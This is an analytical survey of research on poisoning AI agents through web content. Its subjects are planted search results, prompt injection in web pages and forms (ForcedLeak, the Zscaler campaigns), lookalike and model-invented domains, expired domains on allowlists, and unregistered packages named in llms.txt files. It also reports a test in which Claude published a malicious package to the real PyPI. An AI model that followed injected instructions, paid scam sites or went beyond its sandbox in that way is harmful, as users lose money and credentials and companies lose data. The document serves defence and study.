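SearchGEO assumes that the attacker has already solved the ranking problem. The framework sends each agent's first search to the manipulated results, so every attack begins with the planted pages in front of the agent. Its figures therefore cover only the second part of a longer calculation:

chance of success = chance that the search returns the planted page × chance that the agent endorses it once returned

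If an attacker's pages appeared for one relevant query in 1,000 (an invented figure), the 31.4% attack success rate against Gemini 3 Flash would mean about three successes in every 10,000 queries. If the attacker had found a query with little competition, the pages might appear almost every time.

Dong and colleagues make the same assumption in their SafeSearch framework, which adds one unreliable page to five real results in the agent's first search. They tested 17 models on 300 cases covering misinformation, advertising, bias, harmful advice and prompt injection.

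In two other studies, agents had to find the planted material through their own searches. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) developed an attack called WARP, in which an outsider adds a short promotional text to an existing page that people can edit or comment on. They simulated the attack by altering search results before they reached the agent, but only when the agent's own search had returned the chosen page. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* planted false documents in a fixed collection of more than 100,000 clean ones and let agents search it. For comparison, the study also inserted the false documents directly into agents' search results.

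| Study | What the researchers planted | Did the agent have to find it? | Without the planted material | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchGEO | One to three invented results in a list of ten | No | No endorsements in 572 runs | 0.0% to 31.4% endorsed the target, depending on the model |
| Dong and colleagues (SafeSearch) | One unreliable page added to five real ones | No | A screening model gave safe answers in every case kept | 4.6% to 90.5% gave the unsafe answer, depending on the model and setup |
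| Zhang and colleagues (WARP) | About 13 words on one existing page per topic | Yes | No mentions when the search didn't return the altered page | 21.7% to 37.1% of reports mentioned the invented name |
| Salesforce, direct insertion | One false document in the search results | No | Over 20% of answers correct | About 80% gave the planted answer, and almost none were correct |
| Salesforce, search of the collection | One false document per question | Yes | 21.9% correct (larger model) | 22.9% gave the planted answer, and 9.0% were correct |

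The highest figures in the table need the most caution. SafeSearch kept a test case only if its unreliable page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, so the test set favors pages that mislead models. The 90.5% is for GPT-4.1 mini, an old model, in a setup that searches once and answers from the results. The same model's rate fell to 57.4% in a research system that splits up the question and searches repeatedly. GPT-5's rate fell from 18.4% with a single search to 5.0% when it could choose its own searches. In that second setup, it resisted every prompt injection, but misinformation still misled it 8.3% of the time.

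More searching gives an agent more chances to find contrary evidence, but also more chances to encounter a planted page. Zhang and colleagues ran 176 questions through three open-source research systems, and between 17% and 23% of the URLs they retrieved were on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The same pages recurred across related questions, and in one system a single video appeared for 11 differently worded product comparisons. A page altered to include an invented name reached the agent in 57.4% to 76.2% of runs, with the highest rate in the system that retrieved the most pages. When the page reached the agent, the name appeared in 37.8% to 50.6% of reports.

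Some of WARP's design choices favored the attacker. The researchers picked topics on which people often consult forums, and chose each page after seeing which ones the agents retrieved most. All three systems also ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model. But the researchers always put their text at the end of the retrieved material, where an agent is more likely to cut it off.

A second experiment used 460 more varied questions, based on posts in forums about supplements and similar substances. The altered text reached the agent in 21.5% of runs, and 10% of all reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

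Zhang and colleagues checked which sources commercial systems cited for the original 176 questions, but did not attack those systems because that would have meant publishing false material on the live web. User-written sites accounted for 12.1% of citations by Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only three of 748 by OpenAI's Deep Research. A low citation rate suggests less exposure but doesn't prove it, since a system may read pages it never cites.

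Avoiding such sites would block this attack. When the researchers excluded them from one system, its average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though they doubt that the score measures what readers lose without first-hand accounts. Recognizing a platform reveals little about who wrote a particular comment on it. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes forum moderators struggling with disguised promotion, some of it apparently meant to influence AI answers. Reddit told the outlet that it has long experience in detecting such activity.

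In Salesforce's tests, agents gave the planted answer about 80% of the time when the researchers inserted the document directly, but the larger of the two models gave it 22.9% of the time when it had to find the document itself. The rate was still 18.5% with three less specific documents per question, which an attacker could write knowing the subject but not the exact question. After encountering a planted document, agents searched less and reported more confidence, even when they found nothing to support it. The models usually got these very hard questions wrong anyway, so the false documents had few correct answers to displace. The rates could be lower for everyday questions.

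### Planted pages on the live web

False claims have also reached AI products outside experiments. Bi and colleagues describe a televised consumer investigation in March 2026 that spread fake reviews of a nonexistent fitness tracker, which several chatbots then listed among their top choices when asked for a smart health bracelet. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that coordinated misinformation led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

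Criminals have started to write web pages for AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by researchers at the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns that combined search poisoning with prompt injection. Zscaler's *CXO Monthly Roundup* (2026) for July also highlighted this kind of attack.

In the first campaign, a site posed as documentation for a Python library. Its operator filled it with terms developers might search for when installing the library or fixing an error. Text hidden from human visitors and data meant for search engines presented a $3 license as the routine fix for an error message. The page also offered payment in cryptocurrency. The visible page displayed the same payment options, so people were targets too. Zscaler found ten code repositories from the same operator that linked to similar sites.

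Zscaler gave a test agent a browser and a payment tool with no spending limit, in a sandbox where no real money could move. It then tested the page on 26 models. Four made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash was also the most vulnerable model in SearchGEO.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site told models to treat it as DeBank's official site and rank it first. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler included the real site among the pages for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it saw it alongside other pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw it alone.

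The sites and repositories are good evidence that someone tried to make agents pay. Zscaler says that its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", but the tests measure what an agent does after it opens the page, when it has a payment tool and no spending limit. They don't show how often agents in ordinary use found these pages. Zscaler's example of a high ranking comes from a search for the library's own name, which an agent would have little reason to look up unless something had already directed it to the library.

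The evidence of victims is even weaker. The scam's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks. Zscaler identifies no agent that paid outside its own tests. The closest reported loss involved a person who relied on a chatbot. According to Dong and colleagues, a developer lost about $2,500 after using code from ChatGPT that came from an unreliable GitHub page and exposed his private key.

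## Domain names and site reputation

An agent can judge a search result's address before opening the page. *MalURLBench* (2026), a set of tests built from disguised addresses, separates accepting an address from reading the page, because a page can't influence an agent that declines to open it. To judge the address, the agent can compare the domain name with the organization it expects to find and look up what others have recorded about the name. An attacker can get past the first check with a name that looks right, and past the second with a name that has no record yet or has somebody else's good record.

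### Lookalike names

The right-hand end of a domain name shows who controls it. Whoever holds *bank.example* also controls *accounts.bank.example* and every other name ending in *.bank.example*. But *bank.example.signin.test* belongs to the holder of *signin.test*, who has put the bank's name at the front. (Internet standards reserve .example and .test for illustrations and testing, so no one can register these names.) Registrars sell names to the first applicant, and they treat a name one letter away from a bank's as a different name.

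Typosquatting means registering a name that resembles a trusted one. Typosquatters usually change a letter, keep the name but change the ending, or substitute a character from another alphabet that looks the same. People often miss these differences because they skim. A program that compares two names character by character catches all of them if it has the correct name. Blocking lookalikes one at a time is much harder because domain names are cheap to register. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced 444,898 newly registered domains to a single actor.

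*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice a wrong address before they sign in. It used 15 invented services, including banks and health portals, each with an official domain. In the main test, a user gave the agent a link and asked it to log in. Half of the 512 links led to the official site. Each of the others used one of eight deceptions, such as a misspelling, a wrong domain ending, lookalike characters or a misleading subdomain. The benchmark counted a leak whenever the agent submitted any of the user's details to a deceptive page.

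All seven models leaked, at rates from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model. Lookalike names caused only some of these leaks. One of the eight deceptions used the correct domain over an unencrypted connection. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 90.6% of those cases, but in only 9.4% of cases with a misspelled name.

The services were fictional, so no model could have learned their addresses in training, and in some versions of the test the agent had no official address to compare with the link. When the researchers supplied the official domain and told agents to check the link against it, five of the seven models leaked less and completed more of the genuine logins. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%.

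Agents were more cautious when the user had only asked them to sort an inbox. Opus 4.8 leaked in 1.8% of these cases, but it also left 88.3% of the genuine requests undone. Ahmed and colleagues then tried a harder version, in which a phishing message concerned a task the user did need to complete. The agent could find the right address in its stored account details or an earlier email. GPT-5-mini did best, logging in at the right site without leaking anything in 27.7% of cases. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing but failed to reach the right site in every case.

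### Addresses that models invent

Typosquatters guess which mistakes people will make when typing an address, but language models get addresses wrong in other ways. A model that gives a company's web address from memory may produce one that fits the company's name but doesn't exist. If nobody owns the domain, a stranger can register it. Models also invent software package names, which a later section covers.

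*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a 2025 test by Netcraft, a company that finds and takes down phishing sites. Netcraft asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands' websites, using everyday wording such as a request from someone who had lost a bookmark. Over several rounds, the models gave 131 hostnames on 97 domains. The brands owned 64 of those domains, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

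Netcraft's 34% is a share of distinct domains, so a correct domain counts once no matter how often the models gave it. The figure therefore doesn't support Netcraft's conclusion that a chatbot could send more than one in three users to a site that the brand doesn't own. If a model answered 100 questions about one bank, giving the right domain 95 times and a different wrong one each of the other five times, five of its six distinct domains would be wrong, but only 5% of its answers would be. Netcraft doesn't report how often each domain came up or whether the models could search the web. Some of the 28 inactive domains may also have had owners already, as parked domains do.

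The test still shows that these models invented login addresses in response to ordinary questions. Netcraft found that the models got addresses wrong more often for credit unions, regional banks and other smaller institutions than for global brands, and suggests that this is because training data contains less about them.

For *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, Unit 42 tried to provoke such inventions on a large scale. The team generated 685,339 prompts about 913 brands, many designed to exploit known weaknesses in models, such as their tendency to accept a false premise. It gave the prompts to two lightweight models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million distinct addresses. Threat intelligence systems had already flagged 13,229 of these (0.61%) as malicious. Another 809,455 (about 37%) led nowhere, and Unit 42 reports that these contained about 250,000 unregistered domains.

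The figure of 250,000 domains doesn't fit the study's own breakdown. About half of the addresses that led nowhere were invented pages on registered domains, and 39.5% were invented subdomains of existing ones. An attacker can't register either kind. Only 10.8%, or about 87,630 addresses, were on domains that didn't exist, which is too few to include 250,000 different domains. Unit 42 doesn't explain the difference. Tens of thousands of available names would still give attackers plenty of choice. However, the study used prompts designed to cause errors, so it doesn't measure how often models invent addresses in ordinary use.

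An attacker would want a name that models produce repeatedly. Unit 42 varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. At the most predictable setting, 34.6% of addresses led nowhere, and at the most random, 43.1% did. Some invented domains came up at every setting and from both models, so an attacker could find them by asking the same questions.

Unit 42 then watched for anyone registering the domains on its list. On March 8, 2026, both models generated an unregistered domain resembling that of a postal service's online marketplace. Someone registered it on March 31 and used it for a phishing site. Another generated domain, which imitated a postal service's app, went unregistered for 51 days before someone used it to distribute a malicious Android app. In a third case, an attacker had registered the domain, which imitated a bank's, 11 months before the models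 generated it.

These cases show that models and criminals sometimes come up with the same names. Unit 42 goes further, arguing that attackers are exploiting names that models invent, but a phisher could easily think of combining a brand with an obvious word. The list is so long that criminals would probably register some of its names by coincidence, and Unit 42 doesn't compare it with equally plausible names from another source. It also doesn't identify anyone whom a model sent to one of these sites.

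Netcraft considers it impractical for brands to register every domain name a model might invent, because models will keep inventing new ones. A watchlist costs less and can give defenders early warning, regardless of how the attacker chose the name.

### How a domain gets its reputation

If a domain name looks plausible, an agent can check what others have recorded about it. Four kinds of record are common, each drawing on different data.

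| Record | What goes into it | How fast it reacts | Error it tends to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Reports and automated scans, which the list's operator checks | Hours or days after a site appears, if at all | Misses harmful sites, especially new ones |
| Popularity ranking | Estimates of how many people visit or link to a domain | With each new edition of the ranking | Overlooks small honest sites and vouches for everything on a popular host |
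| Domain age | The registration date | Available at once, but a good record takes months to build | Casts suspicion on honest newcomers and clears old domains that someone has hacked or bought |
| Content category | Automated analysis of a site's pages | When the classifier next visits | Identifies the subject but not the intent, so a fake shop counts as shopping |

Blocklists are the most direct evidence of harm. Google Safe Browsing, which Chrome, Safari and Firefox use, is one of the most widely deployed. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) checked 286,237 phishing addresses every half hour for five months. The addresses came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects reports from banks, security companies and internet providers. Safe Browsing listed 18.4% of them, after an average of 4.5 days, but half of the sites were offline within about five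 and a half hours of being reported.

A site that disappears that quickly has less time to do harm, so missed sites are not all equally harmful. But phishing does much of its damage early. Lee and colleagues report that *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that the average campaign lasted about 21 hours from its first victim's visit to its last. *Sunrise to Sunset* covered only phishing related to PayPal.

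Part of the delay used to come from distributing the list. *The Average Malicious Website Exists for Less Than 10 Minutes* (Sjouwerman, 2024) reports that Chrome updated its copy of the list only every 30 to 60 minutes until Google introduced live checks in March 2024. Live checks protect users as soon as Google lists a site, but they don't help Google find it sooner.

*ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps. The researchers ran an automated scam investigator on newly reported web addresses from October 1 to 28, 2026. It identified 4,042 new scam sites, and each of the four protection services they checked had missed at least 71% of them. Safe Browsing's coverage rose from 16.3% to 33.0% in the week after the researchers reported the sites. It caught 44.1% of the sites designed to steal login details, but only 7.9% of other scams, such as fake shops and investment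 schemes. Blocklists are therefore weakest against the sites that a shopping agent is most likely to encounter.

An agent that treats a site as safe because it isn't on a blocklist is relying on a very weak signal. Suppose Safe Browsing never lists an honest site, so a listing is conclusive. If it lists only 18.4% of phishing sites, an honest site is just 1.23 times as likely as a phishing site to be unlisted (the likelihood ratio). The absence of a listing then lowers a 1% risk of phishing to about 0.82%. At 33.0% coverage, the risk falls to about 0.67%.

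Agents may get even less protection, since browsers use such lists differently. LayerX, a browser security company, found that Microsoft's Edge had the best built-in phishing protection of the browsers it tested, with 54% accuracy. The AI browsers Comet and Genspark did far worse.

Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues (2018) showed by experiment in *Tranco* that outsiders could easily change a domain's position in each of the popularity rankings they studied. For Alexa, then a widely used ranking, a single web request could be enough. Some organizations used these rankings as allowlists, so an attacker could get a malicious domain allowed by raising its rank. The researchers published their own ranking, also called Tranco, designed to fluctuate less and resist manipulation.

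Amazon shut down its Alexa website-ranking service in 2022. Even an accurate ranking applies to a whole domain rather than the page an agent is about to open.

Domain age is harder to fake directly, because registries record the registration date. Checking it works best against attackers who register a name and use it at once, as those behind the phishing sites on Unit 42's list did. But attackers can wait before using a new domain, or buy an old one (covered in the section on expired domains). The site imitating a bank in Unit 42's third case ran for nearly a year, so a rule against domains less than a month old would have stopped blocking it early in the campaign. Many phishing pages are also on hacked sites, where the domain already has the age and history it built up under its legitimate owner.

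An employer can use content categories to block gambling sites, but they are a poor guide to whether a site is honest. A classifier may well label a convincing copy of a bank's login page "banking". The label also depends on which page the classifier receives, and Unit 42 notes that attackers sometimes show harmless pages to automated visitors.

All four records contain little information about a domain on its first day. A system that blocks only names with bad records will therefore let a new one through, which Unit 42 describes as a "zero-reputation bypass". Blocking every name without a good record would stop new phishing sites, but it would also block every new business's site. Whoever configures the agent has to decide how to treat unknown domains, because the reputation data doesn't show which ones are safe.

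### Strangers' pages on trusted hosts

A domain's good reputation can mislead even when it is accurate, because large platforms let anyone publish under their domains. Netcraft reports that when Perplexity, an AI search engine, was asked for the address of Wells Fargo's login page, it listed a fake page first, above the bank's real site. The fake was on Google Sites, a free service for building websites. Netcraft says the recommendation bypassed traditional signals such as domain reputation, but checking the domain's reputation would probably have made the fake look more trustworthy, because the domain belonged to Google.

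Attackers use other trusted hosts in the same way. Netcraft reports more than 17,000 phishing pages on GitBook, a platform for software documentation, aimed at cryptocurrency users. In another campaign, someone used tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub repositories from accounts with convincing histories to promote a fake programming interface that diverted cryptocurrency payments. Netcraft found at least five developers who had copied the code into public projects, some of which showed signs of being written with AI coding tools. Netcraft presents this as successful poisoning of coding assistants, but the developers may have found the code themselves.

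Reputable sites can also lead visitors to fraudulent ones. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google search whose top sponsored result advertised a television on wheels. The ad opened a page that forwarded visitors to another domain after about a second. That domain hosted a fake store for the supermarket chain ALDI, with invented trust badges and claims of limited stock.

In another case, a link checker treated a search engine's whole domain as safe, even though links on that domain redirected to other sites. OpenAI's check, described earlier, looks at exact addresses, so it doesn't approve a whole domain.

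*Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents are more willing to trust a site if they reach it through a popular platform. The researchers, from Columbia University and the University of Maryland, made up a refrigerator, built a website for it with a form that asked for card details, and wrote Reddit posts that linked there. They gave card numbers and addresses to Anthropic's Computer Use, an early browsing agent released in 2024. The agent gave the site these details in all ten trials when it arrived through a Reddit post, and in none of ten when the researchers gave it the site's URL directly.

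Li and colleagues attribute the difference to agents' trust in established platforms. But the Reddit posts also contained a prompt injection, which told the agent to go to the site and complete the user's request there, and the direct link came without that text. The instructions may account for some or all of the effect. Putting the same post on an unknown website would have distinguished between the two explanations.

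The instructions in the posts also seem to have mattered. The researchers added images and realistic advertising to some posts, but the most effective were the simplest, which just told the agent to visit the site. In a second experiment, the agent followed a Reddit post to a site that the researchers had deliberately made suspicious, then downloaded and ran a file from it in all ten trials. The agent is now long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence of how current agents behave.

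### Agents on fake shops and login pages

If a site's domain name and reputation don't stop an agent, the agent has to recognize the fraud from the page. *Scamlexity*, an August 2025 report by Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, describes tests of this on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Guardio used an AI tool to build a fake Walmart store, opened it in Comet and asked the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet added the watch to the cart, filled in the saved address and card details, and placed the order without asking the user. In others, it refused or asked the user to complete the checkout.

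Guardio doesn't say how many runs ended each way, so the failure could be common or rare. Because the test started with Comet already on the fake shop, it also doesn't show whether Comet would have chosen that shop from search results.

In the second test, Guardio posed as a Wells Fargo investment manager and sent an email from a new ProtonMail account. The email linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days. Comet marked the message as a task from the bank, opened the link without checking it and prompted the user to enter login details. Google Safe Browsing flagged neither this page nor the shop from the first test. The shop was unlikely to be flagged because Guardio had just built it, but the phishing page had been online long enough for someone to report it.

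Guardio tested Comet again for a later report, *AgenticBlabbering*, and found that it refused a crude phishing page but accepted a reworked version.

Wu and colleagues measured how often scam sites deceive agents, which Guardio's tests did not. Real scam sites soon disappear, and testing agents on them could send money to criminals, so the researchers rebuilt 363 reported scam sites to run on their own computers. They also built 53 legitimate sites for comparison. They gave six models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, ordinary requests such as booking a rental or downloading a program. They counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step, such as making a payment or submitting a password.

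The deception rate ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while all six models completed at least 94% of the tasks on legitimate sites. When asked only whether a site was legitimate, the models recognized 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them. The two experiments used different instructions, so the models may not have noticed the same problems while doing the tasks.

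In 220 of the 492 runs in which an agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which the site said would not count toward the rent, and then paid it. Deceived agents that expressed concern usually cited the user's request as their reason for continuing. Some treated a spending limit as approval for any fee below it.

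In tests on three of the models, a one-sentence warning to check for scams before paying or sharing details cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points and lowered completion on legitimate sites by only three. Warnings did much less in the search experiments described earlier, where false evidence came from several apparently independent sources. The task here was easier because Wu and colleagues made sure that every scam site displayed a clear sign of fraud before the final step. They had to add that sign themselves to about half the sites, so their deception rates may be lower than agents would show on the original sites.

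The address had little effect on the agents' decisions. Hiding it raised the deception rate by only two points, and 3.2% of the responses that warned of fraud relied on the address alone. Looking up a shop's reputation would have required consulting other websites, but when the researchers explicitly allowed two of the models to do this, neither did in 100 runs.

Agents gave away login details much more often in Ahmed and colleagues' tests than in Wu and colleagues' study, where they went ahead in only 2% of the scams that asked for passwords, card details or wallet access. The models and tasks differed, and Ahmed and colleagues' users had explicitly asked the agent to log in. The pages may also help explain the gap. Wu and colleagues' pages contained visible signs of fraud, while many of Ahmed and colleagues' fake login pages differed from the real ones only in their address, which left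 the agent little else to check.

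## Expired domains and names nobody owns

Checking an address letter by letter against the official one protects an agent only while the original organization still owns the domain. If the organization lets the registration lapse, a stranger can register the same name, and every old recommendation will lead to the new owner. Install instructions have a similar weakness when they mention a package or domain that nobody has registered, because whoever registers it first controls what the instructions deliver.

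### How a name changes hands

Organizations lose domain names for ordinary reasons, such as an expired payment card, a merger, a closed project or a renewal reminder sent to someone who has left. Under the ICANN rules described earlier, a lapsed .com name can become available to register again in about five weeks. Many registrars wait up to 45 days before deleting it, which can extend the total to about 80 days.

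Registrars often auction expired names before deletion, and the winner takes over the existing registration along with its original creation date. A tool that checks only the domain's age will miss the change of owner. If the registry does delete the name, the next registration gets a new creation date, which gives some warning of the change. Companies called drop-catchers compete to register valuable names within moments of their release. Many buyers are investors who hope to resell the name and do no harm with it.

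A lookup in the domain name system returns the current holder's records, which contain nothing about earlier holders. While a name is lapsed, links to it fail and mail to it bounces, so anyone who still depends on it has a chance to notice. Those errors stop when someone registers the name again, so a takeover looks like a repair to a program that has been getting them.

### What goes on trusting a lapsed name

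Residual trust is the trust that others still place in a name after its owner has given it up. *Domain-Z* (Lever et al., 2016) argued that it was the common cause of many security problems that people had treated as unrelated. In six years of data, the study found 27,758 domains on public blocklists, and another 238,279 contacted by malware, that had expired before someone re-registered them for malicious use. These counts don't show how many buyers chose a name because of its past, since some may just have wanted a cheap domain.

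*Domains Do Change Their Spots* (So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2022) measured the trust that remains in expired domains. The researchers registered 201 lapsed domains, which received about 650 million requests from roughly 5.5 million network addresses over four months. Every site on the web gets some visits from automated scanners, so the total overstates how many people and programs were looking for the previous owner. Much of the remaining traffic came from software that kept contacting a domain written into its code.

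What a new holder can do depends on who still uses the name:

| What still relies on the name | What the new holder gains |
|---|---|
| Links on other sites | Visitors, including agents, who follow an old recommendation |
| Allowlists | A destination or source that a filter lets through |
| Email addresses at the domain | New mail sent to them, including password resets for accounts elsewhere |
| Install instructions | Control over the code that people and agents download |
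| Websites that load scripts from the domain | The ability to run code in those sites' pages |

The previous owner usually can't correct any of these, because the links are on other people's pages and the allowlists are in other companies' systems. The people who could correct them have no reason to look until something breaks.

Websites can also keep referring to a domain after a public warning. In 2024, polyfill.io, a domain that supplied websites with a free script for older browsers, began serving malicious code after a new owner bought it. More than 100,000 sites had been loading the script. That July, after the attack was widely known, the internet-scanning company Censys still found references to the domain on 384,773 hosts. The domain never expired, so a check for lapsed registrations would have missed the change.

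Certificates can outlive a change of owner too, as the next section explains.

### An allowlist with a lapsed entry

In 2025, the security company Noma found an expired domain on an allowlist that protected customer data at Salesforce. The domain was part of ForcedLeak, Noma's name for an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents.

The attack began with a public web form that companies use to collect inquiries from potential customers. An outsider could put a prompt injection in the form's description field, and the form would save it to the customer database. When an employee later asked the agent to process the inquiry, the agent would follow the outsider's instructions as well as the employee's. It would collect customer records and send them to an outside server as part of a request for an image. According to The Hacker News, the flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on the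 standard severity scale.

A second defense, Salesforce's content security policy, should have stopped that last step. The policy lists the domains from which a page may load images and other material, so a request to an unlisted server would have failed. But the list still included a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had lapsed, and anyone could buy it for about $5. BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* reports that Noma's researchers bought it. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes only what an attacker could have done with the domain, and neither outlet reports a real theft.

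The allowlist worked as its designers intended, matching the domain in the request to one on the list. The match showed that Salesforce had trusted the domain in the past, but whether it was safe to send customer data there depended on who held the domain at the time of the request. The domain cost $5, far less than the records were worth to a thief.

Long allowlists make this kind of failure more likely because an attacker needs only one bad entry. If each domain had, for illustration, an independent 1% chance of lapsing in a given year, the chance of at least one lapse in a list of *n* domains would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 39% for 50 domains and 87% for 200. Large companies renew their main domains reliably, so the risk is concentrated in domains from old campaigns, acquired businesses and discontinued products.

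Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce deployed its main fix on September 8, and the flaw became public on September 25.

Salesforce regained control of the lapsed domain, which closed that route. It also began enforcing a list of trusted URLs on the output of Agentforce and its Einstein AI products, so that agents could no longer send data to other addresses. The company presented this as protection for cases where a prompt injection has already succeeded, which is sensible because injections are hard to detect. But the new control is also an allowlist, so another lapsed domain would weaken it in the same way unless someone keeps checking who owns each entry.

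Itay Ravia, head of the research group Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak, an earlier attack his group found in a Microsoft product. He expects more attacks of this type on agents that retrieve outside material. Both attacks relied on prompt injection, but only ForcedLeak, which targeted Salesforce, used an expired domain to get the stolen data out.

### Instructions written for agents

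ForcedLeak required someone to plant malicious text. An agent can also reach an attacker by following a real company's honest instructions, if they contain a name the company doesn't control.

Many companies now publish instructions for agents in a file called llms.txt. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed the format in September 2024 as a short guide to a website for language models to read instead of the full pages. The file usually contains a title, a summary and a list of links, and software companies often add setup commands. A longer version, llms-full.txt, can hold the documentation itself. The format has no official standing with the main internet standards bodies. It also has no way to show who wrote a file or whether the file is genuine, as webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) points out.

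In August 2026, news outlets reported on a study of these files by Alon Hertz and colleagues at Pandex, an Israeli security startup. The researchers started with about 15,000 companies, including defense contractors, large technology companies and members of the Fortune 500, and found the files on 6,214 live domains. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) gives a total of 8,265 files, of which 120 (about 1.5%) pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. Each of the 120 was on a different site, so about 1.9% of the sites were affected.

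Other reports give the number as 237, which counts individual references instead of files. The two figures are consistent if an affected file contained about two such references on average. The outlets define the 237 differently. 三村 (2026), in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認*, describes more than 237 names that a third party could have acquired. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* also includes packages that had moved elsewhere and outdated details, not all of which a stranger could necessarily claim. Both reports put the number of files at 8,565 instead of 8,265, probably because of a mistyped digit, but the difference barely changes the percentage.

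The unclaimed names included expired domains, package names on six registries, including PyPI and npm, and abandoned subdomains on hosting services such as Vercel and Netlify. These services give each customer a name under their own domain, and when a customer leaves, another may be able to take the same name. ICANN's reminders and redemption period don't apply because the service's own domain stays registered.

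TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists several possible reasons for the bad references, including typing and copying errors, renamed or abandoned packages, and documentation that an AI model invented. The last is plausible. In Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), 1.43% of the 584,107 llms.txt files studied contained traces of text copied from a chatbot, most often an unfilled placeholder such as "[Insert company name]". A publisher who missed that could also miss a package name that doesn't exist.

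Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, also found that 2.54% of the files came from domains advertised for sale. The domain company GoDaddy generates many of these files automatically, and they follow the format's basic structure perfectly. A well-formed file is therefore not evidence that an active organization runs the site.

Deliberate attacks were much rarer in Common Crawl's data. Its search for severe prompt injections flagged ten files, and only four contained real ones. Those four appeared to be jokes, demonstrations or traps set by researchers. The search matched particular phrases, so it would have missed injections worded differently, and Common Crawl didn't check whether package names were registered. Still, a filter for hostile instructions would have found almost nothing in these files, and it would not have flagged an ordinary install command with an unclaimed package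 name.

### What ran the test packages

Hertz's team registered a few of the unclaimed names and published harmless packages under them to see whether anyone followed the bad references. Each package notified the researchers' server when it ran. The first notification arrived within four minutes, from what Hertz identified as a Fortune 500 company, and one from another such company followed within the hour. A few dozen more came later from large companies and startups. The researchers did not break into any systems or take data, and they withheld the companies' names while the companies fixed the problem.

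A quick response is weak evidence by itself, because security companies automatically download and run new packages to look for malware. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes a test by Anthropic in which Claude found a document that told developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. Claude opened an account on the real PyPI and published a malicious package under that name, intending it to run inside the test environment. Fifteen outside systems downloaded the package in about an hour. At least one was a security company's scanner, which ran the code. The document was inside the test environment, so those systems probably downloaded the package for some other reason.

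The test packages from Hertz's team also recorded which programs had started the installation, which is better evidence than download counts. These records showed that coding agents were involved, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. An ordinary registry scanner would be unlikely to produce such records. None of the three companies had responded to requests for comment when the story was published.

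The records don't show how much the agents did on their own. Press accounts of the study omit how many of the notifications involved agents, what permissions those agents had, whether a person approved the command, and whether the code ran on a developer's laptop or in an isolated environment with nothing worth stealing. A user who sees a familiar vendor's name in an install command would probably approve it, so human approval might not have changed the result. Knowing whether a person approved the command would still help in deciding whether to change the agent's settings or the way people review its requests.

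It is also unclear whether the agents in those companies found the names in llms.txt. A record of the programs that started an installation doesn't show where the agent read the command, and a vendor's ordinary documentation may contain the same mistake. Common Crawl cites a study by Ahrefs, a search marketing company, that found no requests for 97% of the llms.txt files on the sites it examined. John Mueller of Google has compared the format to the keywords tag, a label for web pages that search engines stopped using years ago.

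The researchers' controlled tests provide some evidence of a direct link. They tested five model configurations with two command-line agents, and in some tasks mentioned only a vendor's name. 三村 reports that in some of these runs, agents looked up the vendor's official documentation themselves and installed an unregistered package named in it. The report gives no success rate, so the tests show that this happens but not how often.

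People followed bad install instructions before agents did. In *npx Confusion*, written for the security company Aikido, Eriksen describes claiming 128 unregistered npm names that appeared in official documentation as commands for developers to run. The packages had 121,000 downloads in seven months, an average of about 4.5 per name per day. Scanners and copies of the registry must account for some of these, and a few popular names may account for many of the rest.

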